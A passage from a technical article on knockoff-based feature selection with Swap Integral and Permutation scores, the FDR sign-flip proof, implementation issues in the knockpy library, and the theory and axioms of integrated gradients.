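Permutation results depend on the shuffle. If rows 1 to 4 receive the values −1, −1, 1 and 2, all four predictions are wrong at λ = 1, so the Permutation score is 1, and the exact integral up to 5 is 4.5. If they receive 2, 1, −1 and −1 instead, no prediction is wrong at λ = 1 and only row 2 ever crosses, so the score is 0 and the integral is 0.75. Over all 24 shuffles, the score averages 0.5 and the integral averages about 2.44. Results vary less in larger tables, but an analyst with a small table may want to average over several shuffles.

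### Why W flips its sign for any limit

We can check that Swap Integral has the sign-flip property required for the FDR guarantee by following one pair of columns through the procedure.

Suppose we exchange the two columns and train again. If the training procedure treats all columns alike, the new classifier is the old one with two inputs relabelled. It uses the same numbers from their new positions, so it makes the same prediction for every row, and the scores of all the other pairs stay the same.

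After the exchange, the column in the feature's position holds the knockoff's values, and its path leads toward the feature's values. The new classifier uses this column just as the old one used the knockoff, so the losses along the path are the same as those the knockoff produced before the exchange. Likewise, the column in the knockoff's position now produces the feature's earlier losses. Z and Z′ therefore swap values, and W = Z − Z′ changes sign.

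The two curves swap at every λ, so the areas under them also swap, whether Λ is 1, 5 or 10 and whether the area is exact or estimated with the trapezoid rule. The choice of Λ therefore doesn't affect the guarantee, but it does affect power because it determines how much late crossings count relative to early ones.

An analyst can use the data to choose Λ, with some restrictions. Candès and colleagues note that the data may determine the strength of the penalty in the lasso, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, as long as permuting the columns would not change that strength. By the same logic, an analyst could choose Λ from the average of all 2p curves, which stays the same when a feature and its knockoff are swapped. Trying several values of Λ and keeping the one that gives the most discoveries would break the guarantee, because the number of discoveries depends on which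 column of each pair is the original.

### From the sign flip to the false discovery rate

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives a short version of the proof that this property leads to FDR control. Swapping any set of null features with their knockoffs flips the signs of exactly their W values but leaves the distribution of all the W values unchanged, so the null signs behave like independent coin flips.

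To see how this limits false discoveries, let t be the threshold that the knockoff+ rule chooses, and suppose it selects R features. Let V be the number of nulls among them, V′ the number of nulls with W at or below −t, and N the number of all features with W at or below −t. Then

V / R = [V / (1 + N)] × [(1 + N) / R] ≤ [V / (1 + V′)] × q

The rule guarantees that the second bracket is at most q. Replacing N with V′ cannot make the first bracket smaller, because V′ counts only the nulls in N. It remains to show that V / (1 + V′) is at most 1 on average. If t were fixed in advance and m nulls had magnitudes of at least t, V would be the number of heads in m fair coin flips and V′ the number of tails. The average of V / (1 + V′) would then be exactly 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. With a single null, for example, the ratio is 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is 1/2. Without the added 1, the ratio would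 be undefined if every flip came up heads.

In practice the threshold depends on the data. The rule starts from the smallest candidate and raises t, dropping features, until the condition holds. Given how many positive and negative nulls remain, each of them is equally likely to drop out next. A short calculation then shows that the average of V / (1 + V′) stays the same or falls as nulls drop out, so choosing when to stop based on the data cannot raise it. Hemerik completes the proof with a standard theorem about such processes.

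### Symmetric training and random scores

The sign-flip argument assumed that the training procedure treats all columns alike, but real software may not. When two splits are equally good, a decision tree may choose the one on the earlier column, and such ties are common with yes-or-no features. If the originals always occupy the first p columns, a null feature will then score higher than its knockoff more than half the time, so its sign is no longer equally likely to be positive or negative. An optimiser that updates coefficients one at a time and stops early can also favour some column positions.

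Shuffling the order of the 2p columns before training solves the problem, since the original and the knockoff are then equally likely to occupy the favoured position. The shuffle makes the scores random, as do a neural network's random starting weights and the shuffled values in Permutation. Thanasutives and colleagues, who use knockoffs to find the terms of differential equations, strictly require for their own score that the fit be deterministic given the data and not depend on how the columns are labelled. Gimenez and colleagues prove that training may be random under a weaker condition. When an original and its knockoff are exchanged, the full set of scores only needs to have the same distribution as the original set with the two entries exchanged. The proof of the coin flips already relies on comparing distributions, so it still holds without changes.

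### The version in knockpy

knockpy, an open-source Python library for knockoff methods, offers Swap under the name "swap" and Swap Integral under the name "swapint". It has no option for Permutation or Permutation Integral. Its source code follows the procedure above. The fitting function joins the originals and knockoffs, shuffles the columns, trains the model and scores each column. For "swapint" it uses the grid from the four-row example, with a spacing of 0.5 and a limit of 5, and applies the trapezoid rule. The limit is half the one that Gimenez and colleagues used.

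If the label column contains exactly two distinct values, knockpy uses one minus the accuracy as the loss. Otherwise it uses the mean squared error, which extends the method to numeric labels.

With squared error, however, the integral can become redundant. For a linear model with coefficient β, moving one column changes each prediction by λβ(r − x). If the analyst fitted the model by ordinary least squares, the errors are uncorrelated with both the feature and its knockoff, and the loss on the training rows rises by exactly

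λ² × β² × (mean of (r − x)²)

Every column has the same parabola, scaled by a different factor. The area up to Λ is Λ³/3 times the height at λ = 1, so Swap Integral multiplies every Swap score by the same constant and selects the same features as Swap. At Λ = 5 the constant is about 42, and nearly half of the area comes from λ between 4 and 5. Squared error has no upper limit, unlike an accuracy drop, which is at most 1, so the integral depends heavily on how the model behaves far from the data.

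### How the baseline loss enters W

knockpy does not subtract the baseline loss. Its documentation describes a column's score as the relative increase in the loss, but the code returns the loss itself for "swap" and the area under the loss curve for "swapint". With a baseline loss of 0.1 and a limit of 5, every area is therefore 0.5 larger than the area under the accuracy-drop curve.

The default formula for W is the difference between the two scores, so the extra 0.5 cancels. Knockpy also offers the signed maximum, where the 0.5 remains. This formula takes the larger score and gives it a positive sign if it belongs to the feature or a negative sign if it belongs to the knockoff.

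| | Area under the accuracy-drop curve: feature, knockoff | Difference, with or without baseline | Signed maximum without baseline | Signed maximum with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 3.0, 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Weak feature | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The strong feature's signed maximum should be 150 times the weak one's, but the baseline reduces this ratio to less than seven. This does not affect the selection of single features whose scores are all positive, because adding the same constant to every magnitude preserves their ranking. It matters when the analyst tests features in groups and adds up their W values. A group of ten weak features would then score 5.2 and outrank the strong feature, although without the baseline it would score only 0.2.

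Subtracting the baseline first is unsafe because both formulas take absolute values of the scores, which can give W the wrong sign. Replacing a column sometimes happens to improve accuracy, which can make a feature's area negative. If a feature has an area of −0.3 and its knockoff has an area of 0.1, the feature should lose the comparison. With a baseline of 0.5 included, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and W is correctly negative. After subtracting the baseline, the absolute values are 0.3 and 0.1, and W is positive. An analyst who wants to subtract the baseline should use the library's third formula, a simple difference without absolute values.

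### Other traps in the code

Labels with three or more classes cause the most serious problem. Because knockpy checks only whether there are exactly two distinct values, it treats class numbers as quantities. With classes numbered 0, 1 and 2, it penalises mistaking class 0 for class 2 four times as heavily as mistaking it for class 1, and renumbering the classes changes the scores. The simulation that Gimenez and colleagues used to illustrate the lambda path had ten classes, so knockpy would penalise confusing the first with the last 81 times as heavily as confusing two neighbours. The library's random forest option also fits a regression forest to the class numbers instead of training a classifier. The FDR guarantee still holds, since none of this favours originals over knockoffs, but the scores no longer measure accuracy. An analyst with several classes should replace the scoring function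 with one that counts errors.

For two-class labels, the code counts a prediction as correct only if it equals the label exactly. A model that outputs probabilities such as 0.93 is therefore almost always counted as wrong. Its loss stays near 1 wherever the columns move, so nearly every W is zero.

knockpy also scores the rows on which it trained the model. A flexible model can memorise training labels with the help of any column, including null features and knockoffs, and replacing such a column then lowers accuracy on those rows even if it would make no difference on new ones. This affects nulls and their knockoffs equally, so it does not bias the signs. It does add noise to the W values, which can push null features up the ranking and reduce power. Scoring held-out rows avoids this and keeps the guarantee, as long as the way the analyst splits the rows does not depend on which columns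 are originals.

According to knockpy's *API Reference*, the scoring method accepts a spacing and a limit, but the fitting function calls it without passing either. If an analyst gives the fitting function a limit, the function passes it to the model, which doesn't use it. To integrate to 10, the analyst has to fit the model first and then call the scoring method directly, with the columns in the shuffled order stored in the object. The same call can take held-out rows.

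If the analyst chooses a random forest in the library's main interface, it computes Swap by default, unless the analyst also asks for "swapint". The default sampler draws knockoffs from a single Gaussian, so for clustered data the analyst should supply a knockoff table from a better sampler.

### Cost

All four scores need only one trained model, so their cost is mostly the cost of predictions. Let C be the cost of running the model once on the whole table, and L the number of grid points above zero, which is Λ divided by the spacing. Leaving out the single run for the baseline loss, the costs are:

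Swap or Permutation: 2p × C

Swap Integral or Permutation Integral: L × 2p × C

The integral therefore takes L times as much computation. For the table of 10,503 Polish companies with 64 features, Swap needs 128 runs, or about 1.3 million single-row predictions. With knockpy's ten grid points, Swap Integral needs about 13 million, and integrating to 10 with the same spacing doubles that. For the largest table in the 2019 experiments, which has 17,596 people and 284 features from the UK Biobank health study, Swap needs about 10 million predictions and knockpy's Swap Integral needs about 100 million. The runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel.

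Thanasutives and colleagues work out the computing time for a linear model with n rows. One run takes time proportional to np, so Swap takes time proportional to np² and Swap Integral to Lnp². They compare these times with that of a score based on SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features according to their average contributions. For a linear model, that score takes time proportional only to np.

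Much of this gap comes from the implementation. The analysed code copies the whole table and recomputes every prediction each time it moves a column, even if the model gives that column a coefficient of zero. But in a linear model, moving one column by λ(r − x) adds λβ(r − x) to the old predictions, which takes time proportional to n. With this shortcut, Swap takes time proportional to np, and Swap Integral takes time proportional to Lnp. Neural networks and forests have no equally simple update, so the factor of L is harder to avoid for them.

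## Computing integrated gradients

Swap Integral moves one column at a time and needs only the classifier's predictions. Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction, such as the estimated probability that a particular company will go bankrupt. It moves all of that company's features together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the gradients of the output along the way. A gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes with each feature.

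Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Neural network software already computes gradients for training. In one test, they applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most attributions went to sensible phrases such as "how many", but the name "charles" also pushed the network toward predicting a yes-or-no answer.

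### The path formula

Let F be the output, x the input, x′ the baseline, and γ(α) a path that starts at x′ when α = 0 and reaches x when α = 1. (A lambda path runs the other way, from the actual value to its replacement.) The attribution to feature i is

∫ [slope of F with respect to feature i at γ(α)] × [speed of feature i at α] dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

IG uses the straight path x′ + α(x − x′), on which feature i moves at the constant speed x(i) − x′(i). This gives

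IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ [slope of F with respect to feature i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The attribution is therefore the change in the feature's value times the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the path. A feature whose value equals its baseline value always scores zero, even if the output depends strongly on it.

IG averages slopes because the slope at the input can be zero even when the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, but with a baseline of 0 the average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so IG correctly gives x an attribution of 1.

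### Three paths for one product

Suppose F = x1·x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 6, and the attributions depend on the path:

| Path | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| x1 moves first, then x2 | 0 | 6 |
| x2 moves first, then x1 | 6 | 0 |

The slope with respect to x1 is the current value of x2. On the straight path, x2 averages 1.5 and x1 moves 2 units, so x1 receives 3. If x1 moves first, x2 is still 0, so the slope is zero throughout the move. When x2 then moves 3 units, x1 is already 2, so x2 receives all 6.

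Lerma and Lucas (2021) describe such products geometrically in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. If x1 is on the horizontal axis, the attribution to x1 is the area under the path and the attribution to x2 is the area above it. Here the two areas together fill a 2-by-3 rectangle.

All three paths give a total of 6. Each small movement along a path changes the output by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement. These changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the feature scores do too, a property called completeness. For fixed endpoints, the path affects only how this total is divided among the features.

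### When only one feature moves

If the baseline is (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), x1 already has its final value and only x2 changes, so x2 receives 6 and x1 receives 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the same product to show how much the attributions depend on the baseline. For the input (1, 1), each feature receives 1/2 with the baseline (0, 0), but x2 receives the full 1 with the baseline (1, 0).

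In general, if only feature i moves, every other feature has zero speed and zero attribution, so by completeness

IG(i) = F(x) − F(x′)

This result depends only on the model's output at the two endpoints. If a predicted probability starts at 0.9, falls to 0.2 halfway and recovers to 0.8, the attribution is −0.1, because the recovery cancels most of the fall. The choice of path matters in IG only because several features change together, and their order or relative speed affects the slopes used to compute each feature's attribution.

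This is a basic difference from Swap Integral, which depends on the whole path even though it moves a single column. Swap Integral adds up the height of the accuracy-drop curve D(λ), so a boundary crossing at λ = 0.2 contributes over a longer stretch than one at λ = 0.9. Adding up the changes in D from λ = 0 to λ = 1 would give only D(1), which is the Swap score. Weighted versions of IG, which count some parts of the path more than others, do not reduce to an endpoint value in this way.

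### How many steps the sum needs

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m points on the path:

IG(i) ≈ (x(i) − x′(i)) × (1/m) × [sum over k = 1 to m of the slope at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)]

One gradient computation gives the slopes for all features, so the number of gradient computations depends on m, not on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because its output was highly nonlinear.

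For the product x1·x2, the sum gives each feature 3 × (1 + 1/m), which is 3.15 with 20 steps and 3.01 with 300. These values are too high because the formula evaluates the slope at the end of each interval, where the slope is largest. Evaluating it at the midpoint would give exactly 3. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes a weighted version of IG, shows that the error of an evenly spaced sum shrinks in proportion to 1/m for smooth models, but only in proportion to 1/√m when the points are drawn at random. Quadrupling the number of steps therefore cuts the error to a quarter with evenly spaced points and to a half with random ones.

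Integrated gradients takes many more steps to approximate accurately when the path crosses a steep decision boundary than when it crosses a gentle one. Suppose the probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve that climbs from 1% to 99% within about 1% of the path, centred at α = 0.525. With 20 steps, the points nearest the centre are at 0.50 and 0.55, where the curve is almost flat, so the attributions add up to about 0 instead of 1. With 300 steps, they add up to 0.94.

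Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using completeness to detect such failures, by comparing the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two differ. But errors in different features can cancel. If F = x1² − x2², the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1, but a one-step sum gives 2 and −2, which also add up to zero. It is therefore safer to also double the number of steps and see whether the individual attributions change. Neither check tests whether the baseline or the path is a good choice, since every path satisfies completeness.

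The 2017 paper's proof of completeness is also not careful enough for networks, because it assumes only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that the larger of two features, max(x1, x2), meets this condition but has no gradient where x1 = x2. The straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists entirely of such points. They prove completeness for outputs that change at a bounded rate, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path itself.

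### The axioms and their origin in cost sharing

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG with axioms, which are properties they thought any good attribution method should have. They relied on axioms because they could not find an experiment that would tell a bad explanation from a bad model. For instance, if altering the pixels with the highest attributions lowers a network's score, the score may have dropped because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

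| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in output between input and baseline. |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output receives zero. |
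| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal input values and equal baseline values, they receive equal attributions. |

The slope at the input violates sensitivity, as the flat output at x = 2 showed. Some methods avoid this problem by replacing slopes with finite differences over larger steps and passing these back through the network layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two such methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function.

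The formula comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, F is the cost of a project, the features are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their shares of the cost. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the corresponding rule in 1974. Under this rule, all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion, and each participant pays their demand times its average marginal cost along the way.

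### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, larger demands never lower the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, so negative attributions must be possible.

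Without those restrictions, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem does not cover. For the product x1·x2, suppose the path raises x1 from 0 to 3, then raises x2 from 0 to 3, then lowers x1 to 2. The attributions are −3 for x1 and 9 for x2, which add up to 6, the change in output. The path satisfies all four axioms, but x1 gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the output here.

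Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values toward their input values. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average over paths that never double back. They leave open whether a method that is not an average of paths could satisfy the original four axioms.

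These averages include the Shapley value, which moves the features one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For the product, the two orders give (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the Shapley value is (3, 3), the same as IG. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ, in which F is the smaller of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x1 because x1 is the smaller value throughout the straight path, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. IG has a drawback here, since it gives all the credit to x1 at (1, 1.01) but to x2 at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues show more generally that IG can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the input if a network's output has kinks like the one at x1 = x2.

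Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the straight path is the only single path that preserves symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas disproved this with a counterexample. The symmetry axiom applies only if two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. In that case the features must stay equal along the path, but otherwise the path can bend. In the product example, x1 ends at 2 and x2 at 3, so the axiom does not apply, even though swapping them never changes the output. Lerma and Lucas's curve gives attributions of about 3.17 and 2.83 here. They admit that their curve is artificial and would keep the straight line unless another path is justified.

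A less artificial counterexample is a method that adapts its path to the network's gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a proof that the method's path preserves symmetry, because two symmetric features that start out equal change at equal rates. Sarpong and Commey write that the method loses this property because its path depends on the gradients. The proof is more convincing than their argument, because symmetric features with equal values also have equal gradients.

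*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) restored uniqueness by requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. An analyst can then rescale every feature so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. Because all features now start and end at equal values, symmetry requires them to stay equal along the whole path, so the path is straight. In the product example, measuring x1 in units of 2 and x2 in units of 3 turns F into 6 times the product of two features that both go from 0 to 1, so by symmetry they receive equal attributions.

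Their result covers single paths that never double back. The Shapley value also meets both requirements, but it averages several paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn distinguish the two methods by how they divide credit for products. With a baseline of zero, IG divides credit for x1²·x2 in proportion to the exponents, two thirds to x1 and one third to x2, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best for all purposes. The axioms thus support the straight path for analysts who accept the extra requirements, but they do not show that other paths are wrong.

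### Saturation along the path

IG does not rely only on the slope at the input, which may be zero, but flat stretches along the path cause another problem. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) describes a region as saturated if the output barely changes as α increases. The gradient there may still be large, but it does not point along the path.

By completeness, the contributions from a flat stretch of the path sum to roughly zero across all features, but individual contributions can be large. In an extreme case, the function x1² − x2² is zero along the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but the attributions are 1 and −1. In an image network with thousands of pixels, many such contributions are irregular and appear as speckles in the background. The completeness check cannot detect them, and using more steps only makes their estimates more accurate. Some curved paths are designed to shorten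 these flat stretches.

### Why a hard class label does not work

IG needs an output that changes gradually, such as a class probability or the score the network computes it from. Suppose F is instead the predicted class, 0 for class A and 1 for class B, with the diagonal boundary where x1 + x2 = 6. The straight path from (1, 1) to (5, 5) crosses the boundary at α = 0.5. The label is constant on either side, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the crossing, where it is undefined. IG therefore gives both features zero, however many steps it uses, even though the output changes by 1.

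Accuracy has the same problem, because it is an average of right and wrong labels. Swap Integral can still work with labels because it needs no slopes.

For tree ensembles, even the predicted probability is usually constant between jumps. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds the jumps to the ordinary integral. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that if the path crosses a threshold on one feature, that feature receives the whole jump. Where thresholds on several features meet, those features share the jump according to a Shapley value. The method handles boundaries at fixed values of single features, as in decision trees, but not the diagonal boundary in the example above.

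### Averaging local attributions into a global score

To select features with IG, an analyst has to combine the attributions for single predictions into one score per column. In their 2019 knockoff experiments, Gimenez and colleagues averaged each column's attributions over all rows. They did this with IG and with plain gradients, as alternatives to the scores based on accuracy drops.

The description of the method doesn't name a baseline or specify whether signed or absolute values were averaged. Averaging signed values can give a relevant feature a score of zero. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, F = x1·x2, and the baseline is (0, 0). Each feature's attribution is 0.5 in half of the rows and −0.5 in the other half. The signed average is therefore zero, even though the output depends on both features, while the average of the absolute values is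 0.5.

The knockoff guarantee also restricts the baseline. Swapping a feature with its knockoff must swap their scores, so the same rule must set the baseline for both columns. Using zero for every column meets this condition, as does using each column's mean.

The main advantage of this approach is that it needs less computation. The UK Biobank table has 284 features and as many knockoffs, so Swap Integral with ten grid points needs 5,680 model runs for each row. IG scores all 568 columns with one gradient computation per step, and usually takes 20 to 300 steps. However, like other averages of local attributions, the score does not use the true labels, so it cannot distinguish a change that makes a prediction wrong from one that corrects it.

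### Variants that change the baseline or the path

Sarpong and Commey classify the main variants of IG by their baseline and their path:

| Method | Baseline | Path | Change from IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | random rows of training data | straight | baseline |
| Guided IG | fixed | adapts to the gradients | path |
| Blur IG | heavily blurred image | gradually sharper images | both |
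| Integrated Hessians | fixed | nested paths, to score pairs of features | path |
| XRAI | same as IG | same as IG | neither, as it adds up attributions within image regions |
| Conductance | fixed | straight | neither, as it scores internal neurons |

The last column follows the baselines and paths they list for each method. In the accompanying text, they instead count XRAI and Blur IG among the methods that change only the path. Zhuo and Ge's IG² also changes both the baseline and the path, because it uses gradients to construct a path away from the input and takes the end of that path as the baseline.

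Expected gradients removes the need to choose a single baseline, which also sets the direction in which the features move. It averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data:

EG(i) = average over random x′ and α of (x(i) − x′(i)) × [slope of F with respect to feature i at x′ + α(x − x′)]

Each draw picks one training row and one point between it and the input, so the method doesn't have to compute a full path for every baseline. Suppose the model is x1·x2, the input is (2, 3), and the training data are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of 3 and 3, and (1, 1) gives 2 and 3, so the averages are 2.5 and 3. They add up to 5.5, which is the output of 6 minus the average baseline output of 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues confirm that this form of completeness holds for any distribution of baselines.

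Expected gradients uses real rows as baselines, so it avoids starting from an artificial input such as an all-black image. The points between the baseline and the input can still be unrealistic. If the data is clustered around (1, 1) and (5, 5), a straight path from one cluster to the other passes through the empty region around (3, 3), where the gradients depend on how the network extrapolates.

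## Why boundaries crossed early count for more

When a single feature moves, integrated gradients depends only on the two ends of the path. Swap Integral and Permutation Integral also depend on where along the path the prediction changes. They add up the accuracy drop at every value of λ, so a drop that begins early adds more to the score because it lasts longer. How much this favours early boundary crossings depends on the integration limit Λ.

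### The weight of each change

The accuracy-drop curve D(λ) starts at zero. For a finite table it is a staircase, since accuracy changes only when the prediction for some row turns wrong or right. A stair of height d at position λ raises the curve by d from there to the limit, so it adds a rectangle of area d × (Λ − λ). Adding up the rectangles gives

area under D from 0 to Λ = sum over all changes in D of (size of the change) × (Λ − position of the change)

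If D is smooth, integration by parts gives the same result with the slope D′ in place of the stairs:

∫ D(λ) dλ = ∫ (Λ − λ) D′(λ) dλ, both from λ = 0 to λ = Λ

The weight falls linearly from Λ at the original value to zero at the limit. Swap gives equal weight to every change up to λ = 1 and none to later changes.

For a row that the classifier gets right at the start, D is 1 wherever the prediction is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so the area is the length of path on which the row is misclassified. A row that starts out misclassified contributes minus the length on which it is classified correctly. With more than two classes, a boundary between two wrong classes doesn't count, because crossing it leaves D unchanged.

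### Four crossings and two limits

Take four rows, all classified correctly at λ = 0:

| Where the prediction is wrong | Swap | Area, Λ = 10 | Area, Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from λ = 0.5 onward | 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| from λ = 1.3 onward | 0 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| only between λ = 0.8 and λ = 1.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| from λ = 3 onward | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Swap doesn't count the crossing at 1.3, just past the replacement, but it fully counts the row that is wrong only between 0.8 and 1.2, because that stretch includes λ = 1. The integral scores the first row higher than the second at either limit.

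At Λ = 10, the row that leaves its class at 0.8 gains 9.2 under the weighting rule and loses 8.8 when it returns at 1.2, for a net score of 0.4. Any excursion of the same length before the limit would also score 0.4, so early crossings count for more only if the row does not cross back.

This matters for clustered data. Gimenez and colleagues note that the data manifold need not be convex, so a path can leave it for a while and return. Suppose a row of class A passes through a cluster of class B and then enters another cluster of class A. The method is meant to find boundaries like these, which lie between clusters of real data, but the row's score is only the distance between them. A row that first crosses a boundary at λ = 3 has moved three times the distance to its replacement and has probably left the data. Its score is still 17.5 times that of the row with the short excursion when Λ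 = 10, but zero when Λ = 2.

### How far Λ = 10 reaches

Gimenez and colleagues attribute Swap Integral's success to the greater weight it gives to boundaries crossed early, while the row is still near real data. But with their upper limit of λ = 10, the weight declines slowly. The feature reaches its replacement value at λ = 1, so nine tenths of the range lies beyond the replacement. A crossing at λ = 1 counts 90% as much as one at the start, and a crossing at λ = 5 still counts half as much.

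The two clouds around (1, 1) and (5, 5) show what this can mean. Let each cloud contain half of the rows, with independent features of variance 1. The classifier predicts A where the features sum to less than 6, and ignores the knockoffs. The knockoff of feature 1 is a fresh draw from the same cloud, so the moved value (1 − λ)x + λr has variance (1 − λ)² + λ² around the centre of the cloud. The normal distribution then gives the accuracy drop at each λ:

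| λ | Standard deviation of the moved feature | Accuracy drop, percentage points | Area up to this λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 26.6 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 38.1 | 2.2 |

Swap gives a score of zero on average, because a fresh draw from the same cloud is as likely to be on the correct side of the boundary as the original value. The area up to λ = 1 is slightly negative, because halfway to the replacement the moved value is an average of two draws, which lies closer to the centre and is easier to classify. The whole positive score therefore comes from λ above 1.

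The score also comes mostly from boundaries with no data nearby. A row at (1, 1) slides horizontally and meets the diagonal at (5, 1), in the empty corner of the plot. The score is high because the classifier extends its diagonal boundary into that corner, where no training row determined its position. Here the extension is sensible and the feature is relevant, so the integral gives a useful answer, but a flexible network could place its boundary almost anywhere in that corner. Limiting the path to Λ = 2 would reduce this risk, but it would leave an area of only 0.02, too small to distinguish from noise in a small test table. In this example, no limit gives both a strong score and a path that stays near the data.

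### What a very large limit measures

As Λ grows, points near the data contribute less to the average accuracy drop along the path, and that average approaches the drop at points far from any data.

Suppose a linear classifier predicts A when a weighted sum of the features is positive. A row of class A has a sum of 1, and two of its features each have a replacement 2 units lower. Moving the first feature, which has a coefficient of 1, changes the prediction at λ = 0.5, while moving the second, which has a coefficient of 0.1, changes it at λ = 5.

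| Limit | Area for coefficient 1 | Area for coefficient 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 99.5 | 95 |

At Λ = 100 the two scores are almost equal, although one coefficient is ten times the other. Far enough from the starting value, only the sign of the coefficient and the direction of the step determine the prediction. Trained classifiers usually give null features and knockoffs small coefficients instead of exact zeros, so a very large limit gives all these columns substantial scores. Valid knockoffs still control the false discovery rate, but the statistics of null features can grow relative to those of relevant features. This reduces power because the selection rule ranks features by magnitude.

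A very small limit can instead miss important features, because a feature whose replacement is close to its original value may cross no boundary before λ = 1. A larger limit partly makes up for these short steps.

### Results for limits from 5 to 15

Gimenez and colleagues report that their experimental results with Swap Integral do not change substantially for limits between 5 and 15. They give no figures, but this is some evidence that the results do not depend on choosing exactly 10.

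It reveals less about whether early crossings drive the results. A crossing at 0.5 has 2.25 times the weight of one at 3 when Λ = 5, 1.36 times when Λ = 10 and 1.21 times when Λ = 15. Even at Λ = 5, four fifths of the range lies beyond the replacement, so none of these limits confines the score to the neighbourhood of the data.

We would also expect stable results if the curves level off early, whatever the reason for the method's success. If D is flat after λ = 5, raising the limit to 15 adds ten times each curve's final height to its area. The ranking changes only if some features have a large area up to 5 but a low final height, or the reverse. The same features could therefore rank highest because of crossings near the data or because of the curve's height far from the data.

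An analyst could distinguish between these explanations by scoring the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 10 separately and comparing their power. If the explanation of Gimenez and colleagues is right, the first stretch should provide most of the power, but in the example with two clouds it provides none. Their published comparison cannot show which explanation is right because it compares the height at λ = 1 with areas whose limits are at least 5.

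The results for Permutation Integral also fit their explanation only in part. They describe its path as unstable because a shuffled value has already moved the row outside the data distribution at λ = 1. But on the same simulated data, Permutation Integral had much more power than Permutation. The accuracy drop cannot exceed 1, so the part of the path before λ = 1 can contribute at most 1 to an area that could reach 10. Some of the gain may come from that part, but some may come from averaging over many values of λ, which evens out irregularities in the classifier's boundaries far from the data.

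### The same weights from averaged baselines

When only one feature moves, integrated gradients gives a boundary the same weight wherever it lies. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, consider this kind of stability desirable. They note that well-trained classifiers are often nearly flat away from the decision boundary. If two inputs lie in the same flat region and share a baseline, the model's output is almost the same for both, so a faithful method should give them similar total attributions. Swap Integral fails this standard, because a row closer to the boundary crosses it sooner and scores more. The standard makes sense for dividing up the change in output, since that change is almost the same for both inputs. For feature selection, though, a nearby boundary can be better evidence than a distant one, because it is more likely to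 lie where the classifier had training data.

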